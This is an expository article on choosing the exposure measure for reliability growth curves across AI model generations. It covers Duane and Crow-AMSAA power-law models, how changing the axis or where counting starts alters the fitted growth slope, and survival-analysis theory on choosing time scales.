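# Choosing the exposure axis for reliability growth across AI model generations

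## Reliability growth curves and the exposure they are plotted against

Reliability growth is the improvement in a system's reliability that comes from testing it, finding out why it fails and correcting the causes. Engineers track it on a reliability growth curve, which plots failures against exposure, the amount of testing or use during which a failure could have occurred and been counted. They read the rate of improvement from the curve's shape. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of US defence testing, gives three uses for reliability growth models: planning how much testing a new system will need, assessing its current reliability, and projecting how reliable further work will make it.

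Reliability growth curves come from work on aircraft parts and weapons, where exposure usually meant operating hours. AI developers follow a similar cycle of testing, correcting and replacing models, but they can measure exposure in hours of deliberate attack, test runs, user requests, computation or days. The choice of exposure axis (the measure of cumulative exposure on the horizontal axis) changes the estimated rate of improvement.

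### The test-fix-test cycle

The US Department of Defense calls its version of the cycle "test, analyze, and fix". Engineers run the system, log each failure, restore the system and carry on. Afterwards they trace the failures to their causes and change the design, the software or the maintenance procedure. Then they run the system again to check whether the old failures are gone and whether the changes have introduced new ones.

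The National Research Council explains that early rounds bring the larger gains because a system can fail in many distinct ways and the frequent ones turn up first. In an invented example, a fault that occurs every 20 hours will appear within days, while one that occurs every 5,000 hours may stay hidden through a whole test programme. A NASA paper, *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, notes that each remaining failure therefore takes longer to find and remove than the last, so testing has diminishing returns.

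Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply the cycle to AI by treating retraining, a revised policy or a tighter control on the system's actions as the repair. The equivalent of a redesigned machine is then a generation, meaning a released model version that replaces an earlier one after retraining or substantial further training. The analogy is a little rough, because retraining can change the model's behaviour anywhere, whereas replacing a bearing leaves the rest of an engine unchanged.

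### Duane's line and the power law

J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, compared the failure records of several machines under development, among them aircraft generators and a jet engine. Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, reported that very different machines improved at remarkably similar rates. When he plotted their records against accumulated operating time on logarithmic scales, the points fell close to a straight line. A straight line on two logarithmic scales is a power law:

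$$E[N] = a\,s^{b}$$

Here $s$ is the cumulative exposure, $N$ is the number of failures so far and $E[N]$ is its expected value. The constant $a$ sets the scale and the exponent $b$ sets the shape. Differentiating gives the failure intensity, which is the expected number of failures per additional unit of exposure:

$$\frac{dE[N]}{ds} = a\,b\,s^{b-1}$$

Failures arrive at a constant rate when $b = 1$, further and further apart when $b$ is below 1, and closer and closer together when $b$ is above 1. The growth slope is $1 - b$, so it is positive when reliability improves, zero when it stays the same and negative when it gets worse. Sources use beta differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses it for $1 - b$, while the Crow-AMSAA literature, discussed below, uses it for $b$ itself. A reported beta of 0.3 is therefore a weak result in NIST's notation and an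 excellent one in Crow-AMSAA notation.

In an example from NIST's *Duane plots*, a 1,500-hour test produced eight failures, at 33, 76, 145, 347, 555, 811, 1,212 and 1,499 hours. The first four came within 347 hours, while the other four were spread over more than 1,100 further hours. The fitted growth slope is 0.437, so $b$ is 0.563. Since the intensity varies as $s^{-0.437}$, each doubling of the test hours multiplies it by $2^{-0.437}$, or about 0.74, making failures roughly 26% less frequent.

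The machine failed once every 187.5 hours on average over the whole test, but that figure combines its poor early reliability with its better later reliability. Dividing it by $b$ gives the mean time between failures at the end of the test, 333 hours. If the same team kept testing and fixing in the same way for another 1,500 hours, the curve would predict about four more failures and a mean time between failures of about 450 hours at the 3,000-hour mark.

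NIST also has a rule of thumb, drawn from many industries, that the growth slope of a reliability improvement test should lie between 0.3 and 0.6. A tenfold increase in exposure halves the failure intensity at a slope of 0.3 and cuts it to a quarter at 0.6. NIST associates the low end with an inexperienced team or a system whose failures are poorly understood, and the high end with the best that improvement programmes achieve. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a handbook on reliability and maintainability, gives a slope as low as 0.1 for projects that give reliability little thought during development. It describes the slope as a measure of the corrective-action loop, so a low slope is a reason to check how quickly failure reports reach the designers and modifications reach the machine.

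Small differences in slope matter a lot in planning. In one of the manual's examples, raising the mean time between failures from 60 to 600 hours takes 9,000 test hours with a slope of 0.40 and 7,600 with a slope of 0.41. Changing the exposure axis can change the slope by far more than 0.01.

### Crow's Poisson process and counts by generation

Duane's line describes a pattern without accounting for chance. In the 1970s Larry Crow, at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned the line into a statistical model, which engineers now call Crow-AMSAA. It treats failures as a Poisson process whose rate changes with exposure. Failures in separate stretches of exposure are independent, and the number between exposures $s_1$ and $s_2$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $a s_2^{b} - a s_1^{b}$. The expected curve is the same as Duane's, but the model lets analysts test whether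 the data fit it and put intervals around their estimates.

Those intervals are often wide. A second worked example, in NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, has ten failures in 1,500 hours and a fitted growth slope of about 0.52. The estimated mean time between failures at the end is 310 hours, with an 80% confidence interval of 158 to 549 hours.

Crow's version also works without exact failure times. An analyst needs only the number of failures in each version and the exposure that version received, so the method is usable for AI generations. ReliaSoft's *Grouped Per Configuration Reference Example* reproduces an example from the Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) with four successive configurations of one system. The fit gives $a = 0.595$ and $b = 0.780$, a growth slope of 0.22. The last two columns of the table follow from $a$ and $b$.

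| Configuration | Trials | Cumulative trials | Failures | Failures expected from the fit | Fitted chance of failure per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 5 | 4.7 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 19 | 33 | 3 | 4.4 | 0.234 |
| 3 | 15 | 48 | 4 | 3.1 | 0.206 |
| 4 | 20 | 68 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.190 |

The curve predicts 4.7 failures by trial 14 and 9.1 by trial 33, which leaves 4.4 for the 19 trials of the second configuration. Dividing 4.4 by 19 gives the predicted probability of failure per trial. The observed failure rate rose from 16% in the second configuration to 27% in the third. Under the model, the probability of failure declines steadily, and the observed rates differ from it by chance. Sixteen failures are too few to show that the model is wrong.

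A growth curve across model generations would take this form, with "generation" in place of "configuration" and some unit of AI exposure in place of "trial". Separate pass-or-fail trials can be used, at least when there are many of them and failures are rare. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* gives those conditions for using the growth model on one-shot items.

A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as the same system. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* quotes US military guidance that the Crow-AMSAA model is for tracking reliability within one test phase, not across phases. It adds that a major redesign to some extent creates new equipment, so the plot needs a new starting point. A model trained from scratch seems very similar to new equipment. Plotting several generations on one curve therefore assumes that the developer's process is what improves, including its data,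 methods and knowledge of past failures, because no single model persists across the generations.

Steady progress from one generation to the next can also produce a curved Duane plot. Jaaskelainen (1982) showed that this happens when the failure rates of successive tests have a constant ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four generations receive equal exposure and produce 80, 40, 20 and 10 failures. The running totals are 80, 120, 140 and 150. On the Duane plot, a line through the first two points has a growth slope of about 0.42, and a line through the last two has a slope of about 0.76. The slope rises as if improvement were accelerating, even though the developer halved the failure rate every time.

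### Three jobs for one axis

The exposure axis has three uses. It is the denominator of the failure rate, since ten failures in a hundred hours is a very different result from ten in a million. It also measures how much opportunity the developer has had to learn, and the slope can be used to judge the corrective-action loop only if exposure is understood this way. Finally, planners extrapolate along this axis, so they need to know how much more exposure to expect.

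Hours on a test stand worked as an exposure axis because the same unit measured how long the machine was under load and could fail, and how long engineers were watching for failures that would inform the next redesign. The test manager could also budget in hours, and the customer would run the finished machine by the hour. Other measures worked the same way where they suited the product. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* allows test cycles or firings, and *Reliability Growth Guidance 3.0*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), mentions distance.

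Even for hardware, this depended on conditions. The manual assumes a uniform level of testing and improvement effort and prompt modification after failures. It also separates operating time from calendar time, because a programme loses more days to diagnosis and repair early on, when failures are frequent. Growth models generally assume that only the fixes change between tests, and the National Research Council gives an example where this assumption fails. Engineers test a system in the cold and fix the faults they find, but a second test in the heat shows lower reliability although the design has fewer faults. Extrapolation has a separate weakness, because failure rates often decline and then stay constant, according to *The abcd Reliability Growth Model*, a NASA paper. When a power law is fitted to such data over longer and longer periods, the growth slope falls toward zero.

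For AI models there is no single clock. A deployed model can answer millions of requests that nobody reviews, which enlarges the denominator and teaches the developer nothing. A week of skilled attack can teach the developer a great deal about failures that ordinary users would almost never trigger. A larger training run may remove failures that no tester ever saw. There are five obvious candidates for the axis:

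- Red-team hours count the time that people or automated attackers spend trying to make the model fail.
- Evaluation episodes count runs of the model on test tasks, each from its start to a scored end.
- Deployment queries count the requests that users send to the released model.
- Training compute counts the arithmetic operations that go into producing the model.
- Calendar time counts the days or months since a chosen starting date.

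Whether any of these resembles real use depends on the operational profile, which is the mix of tasks and conditions a system meets in practice.

Two studies of self-driving cars both use rates per mile, but one tracks improvement over test miles and the other over calendar months. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) puts test miles on the axis of a Crow-AMSAA model and calculates how many a developer needs to reach a target failure rate. Pan and colleagues analysed Californian test records from December 2017 to November 2019. They divided disengagements, the occasions on which a car left autonomous mode, by miles driven and measured the monthly trend. Disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI, while the 2% fall at Waymo was too small to distinguish from no change. Because this trend is measured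 over months, it doesn't directly show how much another million miles of testing would reduce the disengagement rate.

### No published fit for language-model generations

As of October 2026, no published work appears to fit a reliability growth model to successive generations of a language model. The nearest precedent among learned systems is a study of an image classifier. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) reports that the study fitted software reliability growth models to the classifier's grouped failure counts. Pan and colleagues explain that the failures were misclassifications under deliberate attack, recorded as the researchers retrained the classifier.

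Existing comparisons between language-model generations each lack part of a growth curve. *ProbeLLM* (2026) applied an automated search for failures to several OpenAI models and found that the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-5.2. Without a measure of the exposure between the two models, a growth slope can't be calculated from this drop. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to a trend by regressing success rate on model generation and task difficulty. However, this makes generation the axis, and a generation could represent any amount of testing.

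*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) counted problems reported by users of open models and found 68% fewer for Llama 3 than for Llama 2, but it did not adjust the counts for exposure. The paper presents the drop as a sign of maturation. That may be right, but much the same drop would have appeared without any improvement if Llama 3 had had a third as many users filing reports as Llama 2. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) measures exposure in tasks, estimating each model's chance of completing a given number of future tasks without failure. It compares four models but does not fit reliability growth from one version to the next.

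*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) notes that nobody has published, for any catalogue of language-model failure types, even the simpler discovery curve, which shows how the number of known types rises as more failures are sampled. Pan and colleagues say the main obstacle is that the field has no repository that stores each failure of a deployed AI agent together with the software version and the exposure, in task-hours or tool calls, that produced it.

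## How the choice of axis changes the fitted growth rate

Much of the exposure axis's effect on the growth slope is simple algebra. An analyst who knows how two exposure measures grew relative to each other can often calculate the slope on one from the slope on the other without returning to the failure data.

### Changing units and changing measures

Suppose cumulative failures follow the power law $E[N] = a s^b$ when $s$ counts red-team hours. Counting minutes instead gives $u = 60s$. Substituting $s = u/60$ gives

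$$E[N] = a\left(\frac{u}{60}\right)^{b} = \frac{a}{60^{b}}\,u^{b}$$

The constant in front has changed but the exponent is still $b$. The same is true for any fixed multiple, so a developer can count queries in thousands or millions, or treat every red-team hour as 40 episodes, without changing the growth slope.

The slope does change when the second measure grows faster or slower than the first in percentage terms. Let $u = k s^{m}$, so that each doubling of $s$ multiplies $u$ by $2^{m}$. With $m = 2$, for example, $u$ quadruples whenever $s$ doubles. Solving for $s$ and substituting gives

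$$s = \left(\frac{u}{k}\right)^{1/m}, \qquad E[N] = a\,k^{-b/m}\,u^{b/m}$$

The exponent on the new axis is $b/m$ and the growth slope is $1 - b/m$. If $b$ is 0.8, the slope is 0.2 on the original axis, 0.6 on an axis with $m = 2$, and −0.6 on one with $m = 0.5$. The failures and their order are the same in all three cases. A measure that accelerates relative to hours spreads the later failures further apart, and widening gaps mean improvement in the growth model.

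Slopes fitted to noisy data follow the same rules exactly. For a test of length $T$ with failures at times $t_1, \dots, t_r$, NIST estimates the exponent as

$$\hat{b} = \frac{r-1}{\sum_{i=1}^{r}\ln(T/t_i)}$$

This is a maximum likelihood estimate (the value that makes the observed failures most probable) with a correction for bias. Changing units doesn't affect $\hat{b}$, because the change cancels out of every ratio $T/t_i$. Raising all the times to the power $m$ multiplies every logarithm by $m$, which divides $\hat{b}$ by $m$. In NIST's ten-failure example, the growth slope is about 0.52 when exposure is measured in test hours. It would be 0.76 for a measure proportional to the square of the test hours and 0.03 for one proportional to their square root.

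In real data, $m$ is unlikely to stay constant for long. If episodes grow as the square of red-team hours for a year and in proportion to them afterwards, at most one of the two Duane plots can be straight. In principle, an analyst could use this to choose between them, but with four or five generations it is very hard to distinguish a real bend from chance variation.

### Exposure that grows exponentially

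The switch from queries to calendar time needs a separate rule, because use of a successful product can grow by a roughly constant percentage each month. Let cumulative queries grow at a continuous rate $g$, so that $s = s_0 e^{gt}$. Putting this into the failure intensity gives the expected failures per query:

$$\frac{dE[N]}{ds} = a\,b\,s_0^{\,b-1}\,e^{-(1-b)gt}$$

Multiplying by the number of queries per month, $ds/dt = gs$, gives the expected failures per month:

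$$\frac{dE[N]}{dt} = a\,b\,g\,s_0^{\,b}\,e^{bgt}$$

For any $b$ between 0 and 1, failures per query fall while failures per month rise. In an invented example with $b = 0.5$ and cumulative queries growing at 10% a month, compounded continuously, failures per query fall by about 5% each month and failures per month rise by about 5%. After a year, failures per query are down 45% and failures per month are up 82%.

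Better repair slows the rise in monthly failures but doesn't reverse it. Even at a growth slope of 0.9, far above NIST's usual range, monthly failures would increase by about 1% a month. They decline only if failures per query fall faster than queries grow. The cumulative failure count then levels off, and a power law in queries no longer describes it.

The same record isn't a power law in calendar time either. Its local growth slope at time $t$ is $1 - bgt$, which in the invented case starts at 1 and falls to 0 after 20 months and −1 after 40. A straight line fitted to a Duane plot in months averages these values, so the fitted slope depends heavily on which months the analyst includes.

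### Sahal's result

Economists faced the same problem when studying production costs. They often describe falling costs with an experience curve, in which unit cost drops by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The alternative is a time trend, in which unit cost drops by a constant percentage every year. Sahal showed in 1979 that the two are equivalent when production grows by a constant percentage each year, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) explains.

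The derivation takes two steps. Suppose cost falls as $C = C_0 e^{-\mu t}$ while cumulative production grows as $x = x_0 e^{rt}$. The production equation gives $t = \ln(x/x_0)/r$, and putting this into the cost equation gives

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-\mu/r}$$

This is a power law whose exponent is the rate of cost decline divided by the rate of production growth. In the reliability model, failures per query fall at the rate $(1-b)g$ and cumulative queries grow at the rate $g$. The ratio of these two rates is $1-b$, the growth slope.

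Sahal's argument also works in reverse. If failures per query fall at a constant percentage rate while cumulative queries grow at a constant percentage rate, failures per query follow a power law in cumulative queries, even if the developer learned nothing from the queries. Suppose better training methods cut failures per query by 5% a month. If cumulative queries grow at 10% a month, the growth slope is 0.5. If they grow at 20% a month, it is 0.25. The product with faster-growing use appears to improve half as fast, although failures per query fall at the same monthly rate for both.

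Lafond and colleagues' data contain a real pair of this kind. Neoprene rubber and primary aluminium became cheaper at nearly the same pace, 2.1% and 2.2% a year. Cumulative production grew by 1.5% a year for neoprene and 9.2% for aluminium, and the fitted exponents were 1.45 and 0.21. Ranked by cost decline per year, the two products are almost level, but on experience curves neoprene looks about seven times better. (An exponent above 1 is possible here because cost is not a cumulative quantity.)

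Lafond and colleagues estimated the rate of cost decline, the growth rate of production and the experience exponent separately for 51 products and technologies, and found that Sahal's ratio fitted well. They also forecast the later years of each record from the earlier ones. Experience curves did only slightly better than time trends, even though they used the true future production figures.

A forecast based on experience differs from one based on time only when the growth rate of experience fluctuates, and adding up production over time smooths those fluctuations. Under Lafond and colleagues' approximation, if production grows at 10% per period, cumulative production fluctuates less than a quarter as much as production itself. Cumulative query counts should behave the same way, so a product's monthly traffic could be quite erratic while its running total followed a smooth exponential.

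Separating the effect of experience from that of time requires a large break in the growth of exposure. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found one in American military production during the Second World War, which rose steeply and then fell because of events on the battlefield. Ford's output of one armoured car model peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per car still kept falling, following a nearly straight line when plotted against cumulative output on logarithmic scales. Across several datasets, one covering more than 500 products, the researchers attributed the decline in costs about equally to experience and to a time trend.

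Products varied widely around that average, with some responding strongly to experience and others hardly at all. In their wartime study, Lafond and colleagues also cite a contrary case, in which productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant stopped improving when production slowed. They warn about reverse causation too, since lower prices raise demand and therefore production. A language model that fails less often may likewise attract more users, in which case better reliability causes some of the growth in queries.

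The choice between the two explanations matters once traffic growth changes. The invented product has a growth slope of 0.5, and its cumulative queries had been growing at 10% a month. If its monthly traffic then stays constant for two years, cumulative queries reach 3.4 times their level at the start of that period. Failures per query fall by 46% over those two years if improvement comes from exposure, and by 70% if it comes from the passage of time. The record from before traffic levelled off fits both explanations equally well.

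Both forecasts can fail when the product's requirements change. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, give the example of the Ford Model T, whose cost followed an experience curve until Ford replaced it with better and more expensive cars. They conclude that an extrapolation may hold only while the product has to meet fixed performance criteria. An AI generation that takes on new kinds of task seems to violate that condition.

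### One failure record on five axes

An invented example shows how much the slopes can differ. A developer releases four generations at six-month intervals, and cumulative failures reach 100, 200, 400 and 800 by the end of each. From one generation to the next, cumulative red-team hours double, evaluation episodes triple, deployment queries quadruple and training compute grows eightfold. The table gives the slopes of least-squares lines fitted to the logarithm of cumulative failures against the logarithm of exposure. Its last column gives the change in failure intensity that each fitted curve predicts when exposure doubles.

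| Exposure axis | Cumulative exposure, generations 1 to 4 | Exponent b | Growth slope | Failure intensity after exposure doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team hours | 1,000; 2,000; 4,000; 8,000 | 1.00 | 0 | no change |
| Evaluation episodes | 10,000; 30,000; 90,000; 270,000 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 23% lower |
| Deployment queries (millions) | 1; 4; 16; 64 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 29% lower |
| Training compute (generation 1 = 1) | 1; 8; 64; 512 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 37% lower |
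| Calendar time (months) | 6; 12; 18; 24 | 1.46 | −0.46 | 37% higher |

The first four slopes follow from the power rule. Failures double each generation, so the exponent is $\ln 2$ divided by the logarithm of the exposure's growth factor. Queries quadruple, so their exponent is $\ln 2/\ln 4 = 0.5$. The starting amounts don't affect the exponent. Calendar time needs a fit because months increase by equal steps, so their growth factor shrinks from 2 to 1.5 to 1.33.

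By NIST's rule of thumb of 0.3 to 0.6 for the growth rate, this developer is making no progress when exposure is measured in red-team hours, ordinary progress when it is measured in episodes or queries, and better progress than the best industrial programmes when it is measured in compute. When exposure is measured in calendar time, the product is getting worse. The power rule gives no reason to expect a range drawn from industrial tests to apply to a quantity that grows eightfold per generation.

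Goodness of fit doesn't show which axis to use either, because on each of the first four axes the line passes through every point. Even on calendar time, where a power law is the wrong shape, the line accounts for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of failures.

The second, third and fourth generations add 100, 200 and 400 failures over 3, 12 and 48 million new queries. Failures per million queries halve with each generation, from 33 to 17 to 8, while failures per month double, from 17 to 33 to 67.

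The example puts one series of failures on all five axes to isolate the arithmetic. In a real analysis, the analyst has to divide failures by the exposure that produced them. If red-teamers found the 800 failures, dividing them by 64 million deployment queries would give a rate that describes neither the red-teaming nor the deployment.

### Exposure on both axes of a Duane plot

A Duane plot has a further source of misleading slopes. It shows the cumulative failure rate $N/s$ against $s$ (or, in NIST's version, the inverse $s/N$), so exposure appears on both axes. On logarithmic scales the vertical coordinate is

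$$\ln(N/s) = \ln N - \ln s$$

If $N$ stays fixed while $s$ increases, the points fall on a line with gradient −1, which corresponds to a growth slope of 1. New failures raise the gradient above −1. The plot therefore shows close to the fastest possible improvement by default whenever exposure multiplies and the log gains few failures.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer logs 100 failures in the first million queries. The reviewers then move to other work, and the cumulative count reaches only 103, 105 and 106 as total queries reach 4, 16 and 64 million. The growth slope is 0.99. A developer who had fixed nearly every fault and kept checking just as carefully would get the same plot. An analyst can't tell from the slope whether faults were repaired or failures went undetected, and so needs separate evidence that reviewers were still checking for failures.

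*Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* reanalysed 14 sets of real failure times, most of them from military handbooks. In four sets, the cumulative failure rate rose during the test, ending at two to five times its initial value. In the other ten, where it fell, the paper subtracted the final cumulative failure rate from the whole record and fitted a power law to the remainder over the first 5, 10 or 15 failures. In nine of those ten, the growth slope from the longest available fit was near 1, between 0.93 and 1.18.

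The paper attributes this to a burst of early failures followed by a lower, constant failure rate. Once the burst ends, its contribution to $N/s$ shrinks as $1/s$ for as long as the test continues. *The abcd Reliability Growth Model*, a companion paper, treats a slope of 1 as a sign of well-run repair work. The arithmetic alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because early failures that stopped for any other reason would produce the same slope.

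Subtracting the final rate also strongly affects the result. A cumulative count can't go down, so its growth slope can't exceed 1, and the paper attributes the slopes above 1 that it found to subtracting too much. It also refitted the first five failures of a well-known record of 56 failures using different assumed constant rates. The slope was 0.55 with nothing subtracted, 0.71 with 0.11 failures per hour subtracted, and 1.23 with 0.22 subtracted.

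Other fits to the same record differ just as widely. Over all 56 failures, a line through the Duane plot has a growth slope of 0.28, while maximum likelihood gives 0.07. Subtracting the constant rate and fitting the first ten failures gives 0.96. The Duane line responds strongly to a few very early failures, while maximum likelihood gives more weight to the long stretch in which the failure rate hardly changed. A published slope therefore means little unless the analyst also reports the fitting method and any rate subtracted beforehand.

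### Where the count begins

Multiplying exposure by a constant does not change the slope, but adding a constant does. The power law assumes that counting starts at the true beginning of exposure, and the curve bends most near that point. When $b$ is below 1, the failure intensity is infinite at zero exposure. Littlewood (1984), in *Rationale for a Modified Duane Model*, considered this a defect and derived a version with a finite starting rate by modeling the removal of design faults.

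Suppose the true curve is $a s^b$ but the log opens only after an amount $s_0$ of exposure. With $u$ for the exposure since then, the log will show

$$E[N_{\text{logged}}] = a\left[(s_0+u)^b - s_0^{\,b}\right]$$

While $u$ is small compared with $s_0$, this is almost a straight line in $u$, which means a growth slope close to zero. The fit approaches the true slope only when the logged exposure is many times larger than the missing exposure. A late start therefore makes both improving and deteriorating systems look more static than they are.

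NIST's ten-failure example shows how little missing exposure it takes to change the fitted growth rate. The table applies NIST's formula to the original record and to two altered versions. The last row is a hypothetical case in which the machine ran for 500 hours before the test, and the analyst adds those hours even though nobody was logging failures then.

| Record | Hours counted | Failures counted | Growth slope |
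|---|---|---|---|
| As NIST gives it | 1,500 | 10 | 0.52 |
| First 100 hours and their failures missing | 1,400 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 500 earlier hours added without their failures | 2,000 | 10 | −0.21 |

Losing one-fifteenth of the test removes most of the apparent growth, and adding the extra hours makes the system appear to deteriorate rather than improve. An AI developer could easily make the second mistake by counting queries from launch day but failures only from when it started an incident log some months later.

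Lafond and colleagues had the same gap in their production data, which seldom went back to a product's first unit. They estimated the missing production by assuming that output had always grown at its observed rate, which makes earlier production equal to the first recorded year's output divided by the growth rate. For neoprene, whose output grew 1.5% a year, this adds more than 60 times the first recorded year's output. The larger starting total makes cumulative production grow more slowly in percentage terms, which raises the experience exponent. Some of neoprene's advantage over aluminium therefore comes from an assumption about unrecorded years. The wartime researchers couldn't assume steady growth, so they estimated earlier experience from historical statistics.

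Calendar time has no natural zero, so the fitted growth slope depends on when the clock starts. In the five-axis example, the clock starts six months before the end of the first generation, and the slope is −0.46. Starting it a year earlier, when the developer might have hired its first engineers, changes the slope to −1.98, even though the failures and release dates stay the same.

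## What makes a measure of exposure suitable

We can convert a growth slope from one axis to another, but we still have to choose which axis to use. Statisticians have faced a similar choice in studying lifetimes. An aircraft part's age can be measured in years, flight hours or landings, and the part can look much more worn on one measure than on another. Parts on long-haul routes accumulate more flight hours per landing than parts on short-haul routes. Duchesne and Lawless (2000), in *Alternative time scales and failure time models*, use this example to ask what makes a time scale "good".

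### Choosing a clock for a single lifetime

Kordonsky and Gertsbakh proposed a practical criterion in *Choice of the best time scale for system reliability analysis* (1993). They take a weighted sum of several scales and choose the weights that minimize the coefficient of variation of lifetimes, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If parts with very different histories all fail at about the same reading on the combined scale, that scale probably measures whatever wears them out. The table illustrates this with invented figures for three parts.

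| Part | Flight hours at failure | Landings at failure | Hours plus twice the landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-haul | 20,400 | 5,100 | 30,600 |
| Medium-haul | 14,500 | 7,250 | 29,000 |
| Short-haul | 10,200 | 10,200 | 30,600 |
| Coefficient of variation | 34% | 34% | 3% |

A scale that counts each landing as two extra flight hours predicts failure well, but neither hours nor landings alone do. An airline could use this scale to set one replacement schedule for all its routes. *System state monitoring and lifetime scales* (Kordonsky and Gertsbakh, 1995) describes scales that can combine calendar time with hours and landings.

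The comparison is fair only between scales of the same form. Taking the square root of every flight-hour figure in the table cuts the coefficient of variation from 34% to 17% without adding any information.

Duchesne (1999), in *Multiple Time Scales in Survival Analysis*, gives a more fundamental definition. A scale is ideal if any two units with the same reading have the same probability of surviving that far, whatever their histories. For a unit with lifetime $X$ and usage history $Z$, this means

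$$\Pr[X > x \mid Z] = G(t)$$

where $t$ is the unit's reading at age $x$ and $G$ is a single declining curve that applies to every unit. Such a scale always exists, because each unit's accumulated risk of failure is one. It isn't unique, however. If two parts have equal readings, the squares of those readings are equal too, so squaring an ideal scale produces another ideal scale.

This gap is serious for a growth slope, since squaring the exposure measure halves the exponent $b$. To close it, we can add the condition that a system nobody is changing should fail at a constant rate per unit of exposure. If two measures meet this condition for the same frozen model, one is a fixed multiple of the other while the model is frozen. The condition has to apply to a frozen model, because an analyst who stretched the axis until failures arrived evenly across all generations would get a growth slope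 of zero for every developer.

In 1995, David Oakes added a simplifying condition he called collapsibility. Duchesne explains that under this condition, a unit's chance of survival depends only on its current totals, not on the order in which it built them up. Duchesne gives the example of a model in which each pack of cigarettes ages a smoker by one day. A 50-year-old who has smoked 3,650 packs is then "as old" as a 60-year-old who has never smoked, whether the packs came early or late. Oakes used a scale of this kind for miners exposed to asbestos dust.

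The weights in a combined scale can be very hard to estimate. In one of Duchesne's simulations, with 100 units and a true weight of 840, the estimate was about 30 million. Usage dominated age so heavily that almost any large weight fitted the data. The fitted survival probabilities were still close to the true ones (0.56 against 0.55 in one case), so good predictions do not prove that the weights are right. Duchesne found that estimating the weights precisely requires units with very different usage histories and lifetimes that vary little on the combined scale.

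### From one lifetime to a changing system

Most of this theory concerns units that fail once. Syamsundar, Naikan and Wu (2020), in *Alternative scales in reliability models for a repairable system*, extend it to machines that can fail again after repair. They note that Kordonsky and Gertsbakh analysed aircraft as non-repairable. They think the main requirements for a good scale still apply: it should be scientifically relevant to the failures and explain most of the variation in when they occur.

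Repair introduces a choice between exposure since the system was new and exposure since its last failure. It also leaves fewer usage histories to compare, because one repaired machine supplies only one, while a fleet supplies hundreds. An AI developer also has only one history. Its red-team hours, evaluation episodes and queries have probably all risen together over a few generations, so it can't tell from its own record how many queries are equivalent to one red-team hour.

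Collapsibility fails when a system is being corrected, because the number of failures then depends on when the exposure occurs. Ten thousand red-team hours before launch can lead to fixes that protect every later query, but the same hours after a year of deployment come too late for that year's users. The two histories end with the same totals but different numbers of failures.

Duchesne's analysis also assumes that usage is external, meaning that failures don't influence it. Red-teaming often violates this assumption because a tester who finds a weakness is likely to spend the next few hours exploring it, so failures cause some of the exposure.

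Different kinds of failure may also need different measures of exposure. Syamsundar and colleagues cite work on cars by Krivtsov and Frankstein, who concluded that the scale should depend on the failure mode, with calendar time for random failures and mileage for wear. Similarly, a single axis may not suit both a language model's factual errors and its vulnerability to deliberate attack.

### Execution time, calendar time and usage incidents

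The first software reliability models used calendar time, according to a historical review by John Musa of Bell Laboratories. Musa replaced it with execution time, the time a processor spends running the program. A program that isn't running can't fail, so a weekend with the computers switched off should add nothing to exposure. *Validity of Execution-Time Theory of Software Reliability* (Musa, 1979) tested most of the theory's assumptions against data from real projects.

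The effect of the change is easiest to see in the S-shaped curves that software testers often get, where cumulative faults rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, report that this shape generally appears when the axis is calendar time.

A slow start to testing is enough to produce an S-shaped curve on calendar time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 100 faults and that each remaining fault has a 1% chance of surfacing in any processor hour. Testers run the program for 10 processor hours in the first week, then 30, 60, 100 and 100 in the next four. They find about 10, 23, 30, 23 and 9 new faults in those weeks, so the cumulative total follows an S-shape, even though the number found per processor hour falls throughout, from 0.95 to 0.09. Over the first three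 weeks, a line through the first and last points of the cumulative curve has a growth slope of 0.18 on execution time but −0.72 on calendar time, which suggests that the program was getting worse.

Besides uneven effort, an S-shaped curve may come from faults that depend on one another, as when testers can't reach one fault until they have removed another. Mitsuru Ohba, who proposed an S-shaped model, attributed the shape to this dependence. If dependent faults are the cause, a better measure of exposure won't straighten the curve.

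Execution time has the drawback of depending on processor speed, and so would a language model's computing time, since a faster chip produces the same answer in fewer seconds. Measuring exposure this way also assumes that testers follow the operational profile, choosing each kind of input about as often as users do. *Effect of Testing Techniques on Software Reliability Estimates Obtained Using Time-Domain Models* notes that time-based models almost always make this assumption, and presents evidence that the method of testing changes the estimates from Musa's model. An hour of processor time therefore can't serve as a standard amount of exposure unless the choice of inputs is also standardized.

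Engineers at Siemens measured time in "incidents", each of which is one usage task (Wagner and Fischer, 2006, *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*). Failures per incident is an easy rate to understand, and a company can estimate total incidents from the number of licences it has sold and the typical use per client. A user's request to a language model is a close equivalent of an incident.

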